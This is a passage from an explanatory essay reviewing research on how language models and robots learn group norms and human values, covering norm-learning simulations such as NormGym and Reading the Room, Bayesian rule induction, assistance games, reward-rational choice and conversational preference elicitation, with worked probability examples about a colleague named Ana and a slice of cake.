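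This matters for the dispute because someone who only overhears talk lacks, among other things, correction. Ratings are a limited form of correction, since a rater who marks an answer as rude usually gives no reason and doesn't have to deal with the model afterwards. Raters also seem unlikely to have taught GPT-4.5 much about situations such as mumbling in a cinema, so most of its detailed knowledge of the 555 scenarios probably came from text. But the ratings may have taught it how to use what it had read, for example by making it better at giving a sensible number when asked about other people's opinions.

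Researchers could find out by giving a model the same scenarios before and after the second stage of training. A model that has only learned to predict text follows instructions poorly, so they would have to rephrase the task as a passage to complete, such as a survey report with the last figure missing. If the earlier model's estimates were nearly as good as the finished model's, the ratings could not be the source of most of what the finished model knows about these norms. Even then, the model would have learned from people who were participants themselves and had already put into words which conduct they praised, excused or condemned.

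## Do newcomers learn a group's rules better by acting in it?

A model that can estimate what Americans think of reading in church has been trained on a lot of text about churches. Its estimates don't show whether it could join an unfamiliar group and work out the rules there. To test that, researchers need rules that aren't in any model's training data, and inventing them is the simplest way to get them.

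Invented rules resemble many real norms. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that what a community finds appropriate is often arbitrary, and that people can't precisely state some of their norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. They think norms rest on shared patterns of approval and disapproval. A group can uphold almost any rule this way, so a stranger can't work out its rules by asking which would be useful. A newcomer that obeys an invented rule must therefore have learned it from the group.

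Two papers from late 2026, both co-written by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, put language models in this position. They test whether the models can detect sanctions, trace them to the conduct that caused them, and adjust. A sanction is any response by which a group marks conduct as unacceptable, from silence to punishment. These abilities are part of what Hadfield calls normative competence, which also includes helping to enforce norms. Neither experiment tests enforcement.

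### Two hundred steps in a café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten places, including a café and a library, each laid out as a grid of squares. A language model controls a newcomer who has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Five to nine scripted characters run their own errands. The place has one hidden norm out of 50 possible norms. For example, nobody may leave by the bottom door, everyone must stand still on odd-numbered turns, the queue must bend one step to the left, or people in orange shirts must sit in the top-left corner. Characters can break the norm, but a red cross then appears on them for one step, and everyone can see it. One scripted character ignores the norm, so the newcomer can usually see violations.

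The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. It then runs three new errands in the café and three somewhere else, using its final guess, which it can no longer change. The researchers designed these errands so that the shortest route would break the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes the errand without breaking the norm.

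| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best performance on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The best models did the errands easily but had difficulty working out the norm. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals in the café, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate doubled when the researchers told it the norm.

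The human score overstates how well people usually do. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The researchers counted only the best result for each norm because they wanted to show that people could solve the task. An average person might do no better than Claude Opus 5, and stronger models than the ones tested have since come out.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

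To see what the models learned from, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how close each written guess came to the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70 per cent of a sample of these ratings and disagreed with 14 per cent. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after the newcomer saw characters comply. The stronger models improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, though they kept getting red crosses.

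In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that characters must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other characters made 173 such moves and none received a red cross. The model changed its belief only at step 96, when its own move drew a penalty. But most human participants reported that they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

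Compliant behaviour can be very informative. Suppose the newcomer has worked out that the norm concerns the café's three doors and applies to everyone. NormGym has six such norms, because each door can be either compulsory or forbidden. If a character leaves by the left door without a red cross, the left door isn't forbidden and neither of the others is compulsory, which leaves three norms. If another character then leaves by the right door without a red cross, the only norm left is that nobody may use the bottom door, and the newcomer has learned this without seeing a violation. Seeing one character punished for leaving by the bottom door would have left three possible norms. This reasoning works because NormGym punishes every violation immediately, and no real office does that.

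The set-up may partly explain why the models relied more on their own mistakes than on others'. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, a model's written memory covered the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps on which it had broken the norm. Each entry gave everyone's positions but recorded only the newcomer's own red crosses. Another character's red cross appeared in the picture for a single step, and the memory did not record it unless the model happened to write about it.

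Li and colleagues also trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Practice at judging whether another character's move broke the norm raised its accuracy from 53 to 80 per cent, but in the full test it still never finished an errand without a violation. Practice at both judging and acting raised its success rate to 13.7 per cent. Even then, its guesses barely changed after it saw what others did.

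Acting and taking the consequences was not enough by itself either. The researchers trained two designs of simple reinforcement learner, which don't use language, for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, these learners reached nearly all their goals in the café. With penalties, the two designs reached only 11 and 16 per cent of their goals and spent more than half their steps standing still, which avoids red crosses. They are an extreme case of Hart's people who care about rules only as signs of punishment. NormGym couldn't show whether any newcomer had understood more than that. A norm in NormGym is whatever draws a red cross, so nobody there can break one undetected, like the colleague who finishes the milk when nobody will find out.

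### Saying the right thing to get in

In the other experiment, the sanction is a refusal to talk. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), three language models debate difficult exam questions. Two of them belong to a community with a hidden norm, drawn from a set of 48, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, writing exactly three paragraphs, or replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". The third, the newcomer, is a small model that answers much better when it can read the others' reasoning. If its message follows the norm, the other two share their reasoning with it. Otherwise, each replies "No response" without saying what was wrong. Over 50 questions, the newcomer starts by reading debates it isn't in and gradually takes part in more of them.

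A newcomer that had only a memory of its last ten debates almost never followed the norm, and it got fewer than 30 per cent of the answers right. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, made little difference. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the other members' messages.
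- Infer + Edit writes down what the rule seems to be, then applies it.
- The Contrastive module also looks at the newcomer's messages that the others refused to answer.
- The Theory of Mind module compares the newcomer's messages with the members' and estimates what each member believes about the norm.

These modules helped a lot. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. Results varied greatly with the model inside the module and the kind of norm. Modules handled small insertions such as an emoji fairly well (61 per cent), but did badly when a word had to appear an exact number of times (17 per cent).

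Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that a newcomer needs some dedicated machinery for norms. But the modules' instructions also said that there was a pattern to match or a rule to find, while the newcomer's own instructions said only to find constructive ways of restarting the discussion if others wouldn't engage. The newcomer with only a memory may therefore have failed partly because it had no instruction to look for a rule. Most people who joined a club and met with silence would suspect a rule fairly soon, but here the modules got that useful assumption from their designers.

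Direct Edit learns only by watching, from the members' messages. The Contrastive module can also learn by acting, from the newcomer's failures, yet it followed the norm less often overall. This is weak evidence that failures don't help, because the modules differ in many other ways.

### Rules and habits

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members habits that the community did not enforce. In one debate the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module inferred that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Modules that followed the norm better generally copied more of these habits. The two modules that used the newcomer's failures copied somewhat less. This is the closest either paper comes to showing that a newcomer learns something from its own sanctions that it would not have learned by watching.

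The researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members wordy habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying them used up much of the limit. Most newcomers went on copying and ran out of room. With the strongest model in the module, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Children are more selective. In a 2016 experiment that Wynn and colleagues cite, Stefanie Keupp's team found that preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

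Li's team ran a similar test and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm itself. On one of the other two, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses.

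The two results are compatible. A newcomer in NormGym could copy the pauses and still finish its errand without a red cross, so a perfect score doesn't show that it ignored the habit. Wynn's team, by contrast, counted every copied habit. Li's team also picked norms the model already handled well. When they examined the models' final guesses for all 50 norms, they found many rules with no basis in the norm, including 43 per cent of those Claude Opus 5 wrote down.

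Wynn's newcomers had the evidence to do better. The habits belonged to individual members, so when one member left out the star and the other kept talking to that member, a careful reader could infer that the star was optional. The newcomers had transcripts of such exchanges but mostly failed to infer this.

Neither paper directly compares watching with acting. An appendix to *Reading the Room* compares two schedules for moving the newcomer from observing to participating. Participation rises steeply at first on one and steadily on the other, and the main failures, including the copying, appeared on both. But both schedules start with observation alone and end with participation alone, so no newcomer took part from the beginning or only watched throughout. In NormGym, too, every model both watched and acted.

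### Learning norms without sanctions

An earlier experiment shows how much a learner can pick up from other agents' actions alone. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated a village where characters pick apples beside a river that gradually gets dirty. Three experienced characters follow up to five norms, for example that nobody takes apples from another character's land and that cleaners clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent dirty. A newcomer lives among them but learns only from what they do, and nobody punishes anybody.

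The newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible norms. It assumes that the others all follow the same ones and otherwise try to get apples efficiently. If a character walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, that is odd behaviour for someone who wants apples, unless there is a rule against taking them. The newcomer updates its belief in each norm *ν* after each action *a* by Bayes' rule:

P(*ν* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *ν*) P(*ν*)

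Suppose the newcomer starts out 5 per cent confident that the rule exists, or odds of 1 to 19, and that walking past is three times as likely with the rule as without it. Each time the newcomer sees this happen, the odds triple. After six times they are 729 to 19, or about 97 per cent, which is above the 95 per cent at which the newcomer counts a rule as learned.

With five norms in force, the newcomer had learned 83 per cent of them on average after 300 steps. Methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions of steps for comparable tasks. But only about a third of the norms the newcomer believed in were real. Some of the others were near-duplicates, such as the same rule with a threshold of 40 per cent instead of 30. Others came from coincidences. For instance, the cleaner kept the river from getting more than 55 per cent dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move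 when it was that dirty and concluded that nobody may. The newcomer also tended to miss a real norm, that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples, because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time.

The newcomer learned so fast because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had given it the information that the others wanted apples and how they planned their routes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it already had the planner and most of the reward, and had to find only the rules that limited how the others pursued that reward. A machine in Ana's office would have no list of 68 candidate rules and much less information about what her colleagues wanted.

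Still, the simulation shows that a suitable program can learn a lot from compliant behaviour, which language models in NormGym largely ignored. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, found a similar gap in a task without norms. Ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown payoffs, and could look at what another agent had just chosen and earned. A simple algorithm earned more when it could look. Three fairly small language models did not clearly earn more for a given amount of computation when they could look. They often copied good options, but some stopped exploring, and some spent so long deciding whom to copy that they ran out of computation before choosing anything.

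### How people join a forum

People seem to adjust to a group before it can correct them. In *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020) studied political forums on Reddit, where the share of toxic comments differed between forums but stayed stable within each. Newcomers nearly matched a forum's level in their first comment there. The same people had written differently in other political forums the month before, and they kept writing the same way in those forums afterward. So they had learned what was normal in the new forum, presumably by reading other people's comments and the posted rules, rather than becoming politer or ruder in general.

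Missing comments may exaggerate this effect. The researchers couldn't recover 57 per cent of the comments that moderators had removed. Most of these had disappeared within 30 seconds, probably because a program deleted them. If newcomers wrote many of the missing comments, they were less well adjusted to the group than they appear. The newcomers had also probably received plenty of replies elsewhere on Reddit, so they were experienced participants joining another group, much like the anthropologists and lawyers who understand other people's norms from the outside.

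Feedback on users' own posts also affects their later behavior. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) reports that Reddit users whose posts received upvotes went on to break fewer norms than they otherwise would have, and that newcomers' later posts became more like the one that earned approval.

### The last slice

The language models missed some things they could have observed, so those failures come from limits of the models or of the memory their designers gave them. But observation has a limit that better models would not remove. Suppose nobody in Ana's office ever takes the last slice of cake. There may be a rule against it, or her colleagues may all happen to be full by then. An observer sees the same thing in both cases, and watching for longer won't settle the question.

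Earlier norm-learning software has had this problem too. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) describes a popular technique that waits for a sign that somebody has broken a norm and then works out what they did wrong. If everybody complies, the technique can't learn the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer can learn without violations, but only by assuming that it knows what people would do if there were no rule. It was wrong about the dirty river because it overlooked another explanation.

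Somebody who works in the office can take the last slice and see what happens. An observer has to wait for someone else to do it, perhaps a visitor who doesn't know the norm. Li's team ensured this would happen by including a character who ignored the norm. In Wynn's debates the members never broke theirs, so only the newcomer's own messages could show what the community would refuse. One module correctly inferred that messages had to include "As an AI language model", but also inferred, wrongly, that they had to contain clear, structured reasoning. Both members always reasoned clearly, so nothing they said could correct the mistake. To discover it, the newcomer would have had to send them a muddled message that included the right phrase.

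A sanction alone may not reveal much, since "No response" doesn't show which part of a message was wrong. To find out, the newcomer needs to change one thing at a time. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether the group would still have refused a message without a particular feature. A participant can test this by sending the message without that feature, if it thinks to do so.

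Trying things out can also change the norms. In another of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, three newcomers started with no established norms. Each tentatively followed rules that it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence for those rules. They ended up agreeing on a set of norms, many of them useless. Similarly, if a robot leaves the last slice because it suspects a rule, Ana's colleagues may start to think there is one. This gives some support to the constitutive claim, at least for norms, because no rule existed until the participants began to act as if one did. But an observer who arrived later could still learn it.

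Watching also helps little with rules for a position that nobody else holds. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated several generations, a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from, and the villagers eventually forgot all the duties they had started with, even when they lived for 600 steps. A machine that joins Ana's office may have no predecessor. It can see that her oldest friend teases her about the cake and that nobody minds, but not whether a machine may do the same. It could tease her and watch how people react, but if the teasing is unacceptable from a machine, it will find out only after hurting her.

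## What do questions and answers add to observation?

The machine in Ana's office could ask her whether she'd mind being teased, instead of teasing her and watching how people react. Asking is easy, and her answer might reveal something that watching never would. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail what a learner gains when the people it studies know about it and can reply. Questions and tests narrow the possibilities, sometimes very quickly, but how far depends on what the learner assumes about the way people answer.

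### A game with one secret

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not model this teaching or questioning, because it assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching.

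Their alternative is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and *θ* is what the person wants. Only the person knows *θ*. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of *θ* and updates these probabilities as it sees what she does. The robot's score is her reward, so when it learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself. Both do better if the robot learns *θ*, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask, even if nobody instructs them to communicate.

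Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she thinks only about her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips but can't tell how strongly, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot infers that she hardly cares and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour to get their wishes across.

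In the game, *θ* exists before play begins and the person knows it, so the game fits the epistemic claim but not the constitutive one. If Ana and her friends partly settle what she values when they argue about the slice, there is no *θ* for her to know beforehand.

### Taking an action as a message

A robot that ignores a person's wish to teach can fail no matter how rational it believes her to be. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show this with toy blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks, starting with two already stacked. The person wants either an L or a second shape. She could put the next block on top or at the side to make the L, but has to put it at the side to make the second shape.

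She puts it at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone reasons that someone who wanted the second shape was certain to do this, while someone who wanted the L had an even chance of doing it. If the robot gave the second shape a probability of *b* beforehand, it now gives it

2*b* / (1 + *b*)

When *b* is 0.25, this comes to 0.4. The robot still assigns the L a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and ruins the shape she wanted. Whenever *b* is below one third, she has no move that can prevent this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

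The ceiling disappears if each player takes the other into account. Someone who wanted the L and knew that the robot was trying to guess her goal would put her block on top, because that move makes sense only for an L. A robot that expects her to think this way will infer from a block at the side that she wants the second shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a class of games including this one, a single round of such reasoning lets the robot identify the goal after one move and gives the best possible pair of strategies. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found the same pattern in larger assistance games, where the person's best strategy was to teach and the robot's was to treat her actions as teaching.

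This gain depends on an extra assumption about the person. Somebody who wants an L and puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot may now get the wrong shape, although the more literal robot would have got it right. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this objection that their robot responds more to what people do whether or not the assumption is true, which gives people more control over the outcome. That should reassure only someone who knows how the robot will interpret her moves. Ana may push her plate towards the machine as a hint, or just to make room for her laptop.

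### Choosing what to test

A learner can learn more if it can choose the situations in which it sees people act. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) divide what a person wants in a task into the task's goal, which the learner knows, and the concerns she brings to every task, such as staying healthy and not breaking the law. The learner can't identify these concerns by watching her in a single task, because of the degeneracy that Ng and Russell recognised.

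If the learner can set the tasks, it can use binary search to find how much each situation is worth to the demonstrator. It gives her a choice between a situation of unknown worth and one worth zero, adds a known bonus or penalty to the first, and sees which she picks. Each choice halves the range in which the unknown worth can lie. Ten tests narrow a range of −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002. One set of tests can cover every situation at once, so the number of demonstrations grows only as log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the error the learner will tolerate. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown, and it doesn't affect what anyone should do.

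This is compatible with the impossibility result about planners and rewards, because Amin and colleagues assume that the person always chooses optimally. The weak-willed Ana does not, because her preference reverses as the cake gets closer. Suppose the cake and the later benefit are worth 4 and 10 to her, as before. If the machine stands beside the cake and offers her money to refuse it, the machine will find that she needs at least 1.5 and conclude that she values the cake more than the benefit. If it instead asks her for a binding decision a week ahead, it will find that she would agree to eat the cake only if paid about 3.3 on the day, and conclude the opposite. Both measurements are accurate, so the machine needs an assumption about which one reflects her values.

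*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulations that tests can sometimes expose an error in a person's thinking. The simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with unknown probabilities, as a person might choose between places to have lunch, and the observer sees only the choices. Suppose she misjudges a quarter of her good meals as bad. A café that is good 80 per cent of the time will seem to her to be good 60 per cent of the time. She'll choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the café really were good 60 per cent of the time, so an observer who doesn't know how good the café is can't tell from her choices whether she is biased. Standard classifiers, given thousands of simulated histories, did no better than chance at detecting the bias.

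A user with confirmation bias, by contrast, discounts bad meals at a café she already believes is good. If the observer arranges one bad meal after another, an unbiased user goes elsewhere while the biased one keeps coming back. In the simulations, the observer could tell the two apart about 95 per cent of the time after 16 arranged failures.

The two results concern different biases, so they don't show that intervention succeeds where watching must fail. An observer learns nothing from arranged failures about the user who misjudges a quarter of her good meals, and Biechy and colleagues leave open whether patient watching could detect confirmation bias. They also think that 16 failures in a row would drive real people away, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Asking the user how lunch was would be simpler, but they kept her opinions from the observer, partly because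 a chatbot that hears a biased user's opinions may start repeating them back to her.

### Every response is a choice

Answers come in words, while a reward function gives numbers to what a robot does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to get from one to the other. They treat anything a person does in response to a robot as a choice *c* from a set of options. Each option corresponds to some robot behaviour, *ψ*(*c*), and people are more likely to choose an option the better the corresponding behaviour is for them:

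P(*c* | *r*) ∝ exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*)))

Here *r* is the reward function, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random.

One of their examples is a person switching off a robot when she could have let it carry on. Suppose that carrying on is worth 1 less to her than stopping on one hypothesis and 1 more on a rival hypothesis, and that *β* is 2. She would then press the switch with a probability of 0.88 on the first hypothesis and 0.12 on the second, so pressing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about seven. A learner can treat a reproach in the same way, since the speaker could have kept quiet. Even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence, because somebody chose to line them up. Researchers still use this approach, for instance to combine several kinds of feedback from several environments in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment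 Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

The learner often has to guess what options a person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may guess wrong. Suppose Ana's manager offers her cake and she says "Lovely, thank you". Her answer isn't good evidence that she wants some unless she felt free to refuse.

Her answer also depends on what she was thinking about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a learner that takes this into account. In one example, someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. She keeps the mug well away from the laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person sitting there. The robot detects from the demonstrations which considerations she handled consistently and which she neglected. A language model helps it set aside irrelevant ones, such as the position of an apple. The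 robot keeps what it has learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to have learned about the person, and asks her to compare two movements that differ mainly in how close the mug comes to the person. It also tells her to concentrate on that distance.

In simulation, starting from this corrected belief beat a standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the corrected belief and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together. The calculation gives each consideration its own *β*, which is zero for anything the person isn't attending to. If she ignores the instruction and thinks about the laptop, the robot will misinterpret her answer. The robot also needs a list of the considerations that might matter before it can ask about any of them.

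*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that any method of learning rewards contains a model of the person who supplied the data. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates a person's priorities from the process that turns them into responses, because people may weigh the same considerations differently when the question is worded differently. This applies the earlier division between reward and planner to what people say.

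### Three readings of Ana, and a fourth

To calculate what the learner can gain from an answer, suppose it gives a probability of one third to each of the three readings of Ana's slice: she is weak-willed, she values cake and would say so, or she values cake but says what sounds respectable. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each event.

Ana eats the cake. This is equally likely under all three readings, so seeing it doesn't change their probabilities, and neither would seeing her eat a hundred slices.

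The learner then asks Ana whether she wants to stop, and she says she does. Suppose the weak-willed Ana and the respectable cake-lover would each say this with probability 0.9, and the candid cake-lover with probability 0.2. Next, a friend holds her to what she said, and she accepts the rebuke and changes her behavior. The weak-willed Ana would do this with probability 0.8, and each of the others with probability 0.3.

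| After this event | Weak-willed | Values cake and says so | Values cake, sounds respectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| She eats the cake | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| She says she wants to stop | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| She accepts the rebuke and changes course | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The likelihoods are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Her answer is evidence against the reading that she is a candid cake-lover, and her response to the rebuke separates the two readings that her answer didn't distinguish. An overhearer could do the same calculation if a friend had asked the question. A learner that asks for itself can choose the question instead of waiting for someone else to think of it.

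The answer is informative only because the candid cake-lover would probably have answered differently. If everybody in the office claimed to be cutting down on sugar, there might be a 0.9 probability that she too would say she wants to stop. The answer would then leave the probability of each of the three readings at one third. The learner therefore needs to know how people in the office talk to tell whether the answer is informative.

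Now suppose Ana mainly wants her friends' approval, and changes her behaviour only when someone is watching. She would be as likely as the weak-willed Ana to say she wants to stop, and as likely to change course in front of the friend who rebuked her. A learner that starts with a probability of one quarter on each of the four readings ends with 0.41 for weak will, 0.41 for approval, and 0.03 and 0.15 for the two kinds of cake-lover. Further questions and rebukes won't separate weak will from approval as long as both Anas would respond in the same way. The difference affects how to help her, because the weak-willed Ana needs the cake out of reach, while the one who wants approval might welcome a slice after her colleagues have gone home.

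Ana's behavior when she believes she is alone could show whether she is weak-willed or seeking approval. Taking part is a disadvantage here, because a machine that questions Ana and holds her to her word is another audience. A hidden camera would work better, if using one were acceptable, but it would still need to record several slices, since weak-willed people also eat cake alone. Suppose the weak-willed Ana finishes an unattended slice with a probability of 0.6 and the approval-seeker with a probability of 0.9. Each slice she finishes then shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Starting from even odds, after five unattended slices, all eaten, the odds would be about 7.6 to 1 that she wants approval.

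Some formal models leave out the possibility that people choose their words for effect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the assistance game as a signalling game, in which one player sends a message and the other acts on it. The sender's hidden type includes both her preferences and how far she falls short of perfect rationality. Each type can send only one message, so the sender has no choice about what to say.

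Answering a question is also something Ana does, so the learner needs a planner for her talk as well as for her eating. Questions can eliminate readings when the learner already knows roughly how each kind of person would reply, and that knowledge is a normative assumption. Without it, the learner can't rule out even the reversed Ana, who may want to be ill and always say the opposite of what she wants. The learner also can't consider a reading that isn't on its list, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the readings somebody has included. Nothing in the first calculation showed that the fourth reading was missing.

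### Does a value learner need language?

In *The linguistic dead zone of value-aligned agency, natural and artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. LaCroix treats alignment as what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another, as an employee does for an employer, without knowing everything the other knows. To overcome this problem, the two must share information, and more complicated information requires a richer means of communication. Human values are extremely complicated, and language is the only means we know of that seems rich enough to convey them.

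People do pass on information without words, though. The person in the paperclip example conveyed a mild preference by making one item of each kind, and a learner that can choose its tests can measure a reward function very precisely without anybody speaking. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two players who start with no common language. In every round, the person wants something that the assistant can't see. She acts, the assistant responds, and both see how well it went. Her actions have to signal what she wants while also getting things done. The paper gives both players efficient learning procedures that guarantee them, on average over many rounds, at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*) of the reward that the best pair of fixed strategies would have achieved. It also proves that no efficient procedure can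 guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

This evidence against LaCroix is weaker than it looks. The assistant sees the reward after every round, so it always learns how well it has served the person, which no machine in Ana's office could. The players also choose from fixed lists of wants and actions, whereas Ana's vow has exceptions for birthdays, and perhaps for funerals, and her friends may one day have to decide about honey. A choice between two desserts can only help the learner decide among possibilities it already represents. But if Ana says "It's my sister's birthday, so this one doesn't count", she can introduce a consideration that nobody had listed. She might also mention that she behaves differently when her friends are around, which would give the learner its missing fourth reading.

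That makes language extremely useful, but it doesn't show that language is necessary. A defender of the argument can dismiss any success without language as not "robust" enough. LaCroix's article in *Philosophical Studies* describes the requirement, if it is real, as a "significantly burdensome lower bound" on the possibility of aligning values. Language models make the requirement easier to meet, at least if talking to one counts as linguistic communication. Language would not be enough by itself anyway, since the Ana who wants approval speaks it as fluently as the others.

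The argument also gives stronger support to the claim that a value learner needs language than to the claim that it needs conversation. Its central premise is that information has to get from one party to the other, and a machine can get that information by overhearing Ana explain the birthday rule to a friend.

The learner needs conversation when it has to know something that nobody would otherwise say. Ana's friends may never have had a reason to discuss honey, so the machine could listen for years without hearing it mentioned. But it could ask Ana at any time, and if she has no answer ready, the question might lead her to decide for the first time.

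## What have value learners that hold conversations achieved?

Language models can ask people open questions and follow up on the answers. A friend who asked Ana whether honey counts as a sweet would probably want to know why. He might remind her of what she had said about birthdays, object if her answer made no sense, and accept her correction if she said he had misunderstood her. Since 2023, researchers have built several learners that do some of these things. The results need careful reading, because people can feel understood by a learner that predicts their choices no better than before.

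### Why ask for reasons?

Most value learners try to find out what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls the view behind this "preferentist". On this view, people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, and a machine serves them well by satisfying those preferences too. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for weighing one value against another. Their preferences also change with time and circumstances, so there may be no settled ranking for a machine to discover.

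A preference ranking can also leave out what a helper most needs to know, which is why the person has those preferences. Suppose Ana prefers fruit to cake, and a colleague brings in a cake made without sugar. She may want a slice if she is worried about her blood sugar, but probably not if she is trying to stop eating whenever she is bored. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences record what people choose but not why. A ranking looks the same whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or under pressure from other people. Ranking situations in much finer detail might capture such differences, but the list would become impractically long.

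They think written principles have a similar weakness. A chatbot told to be helpful can't work out from that instruction whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

*Beyond Preferences* proposes that a machine should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in it should negotiate those norms. When Ana asks for cake, a machine that orders food for the office could then respond differently from one she has asked to help her keep her vow. A reply, *Position* (2026), accepts the case against preferences but doubts this remedy. If the people negotiating hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values, so the reply calls for some minimum standards that are not open to negotiation. Under either proposal, a learner must find out more than which option a person would pick.

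### Five minutes on stealing bread

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had people talk for five minutes with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Each conversation was about which articles the person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, yes-or-no questions, or made up tricky cases for the person to judge. It then used the transcript to estimate how likely that person was to say yes to new cases.

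A conversation can bring out distinctions that a list of verdicts would not show. One participant accepted stealing bread to feed a family but objected to stealing it to get back at the company that made it. A yes to the first case alone would not have revealed that the motive mattered.

Some of the 388 people in the study wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled example articles instead of having a conversation with GPT-4. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. The advantage over these simpler methods was statistically significant for articles and email addresses but not for bread. For bread, the conversation still led to better predictions than having no information about the person.

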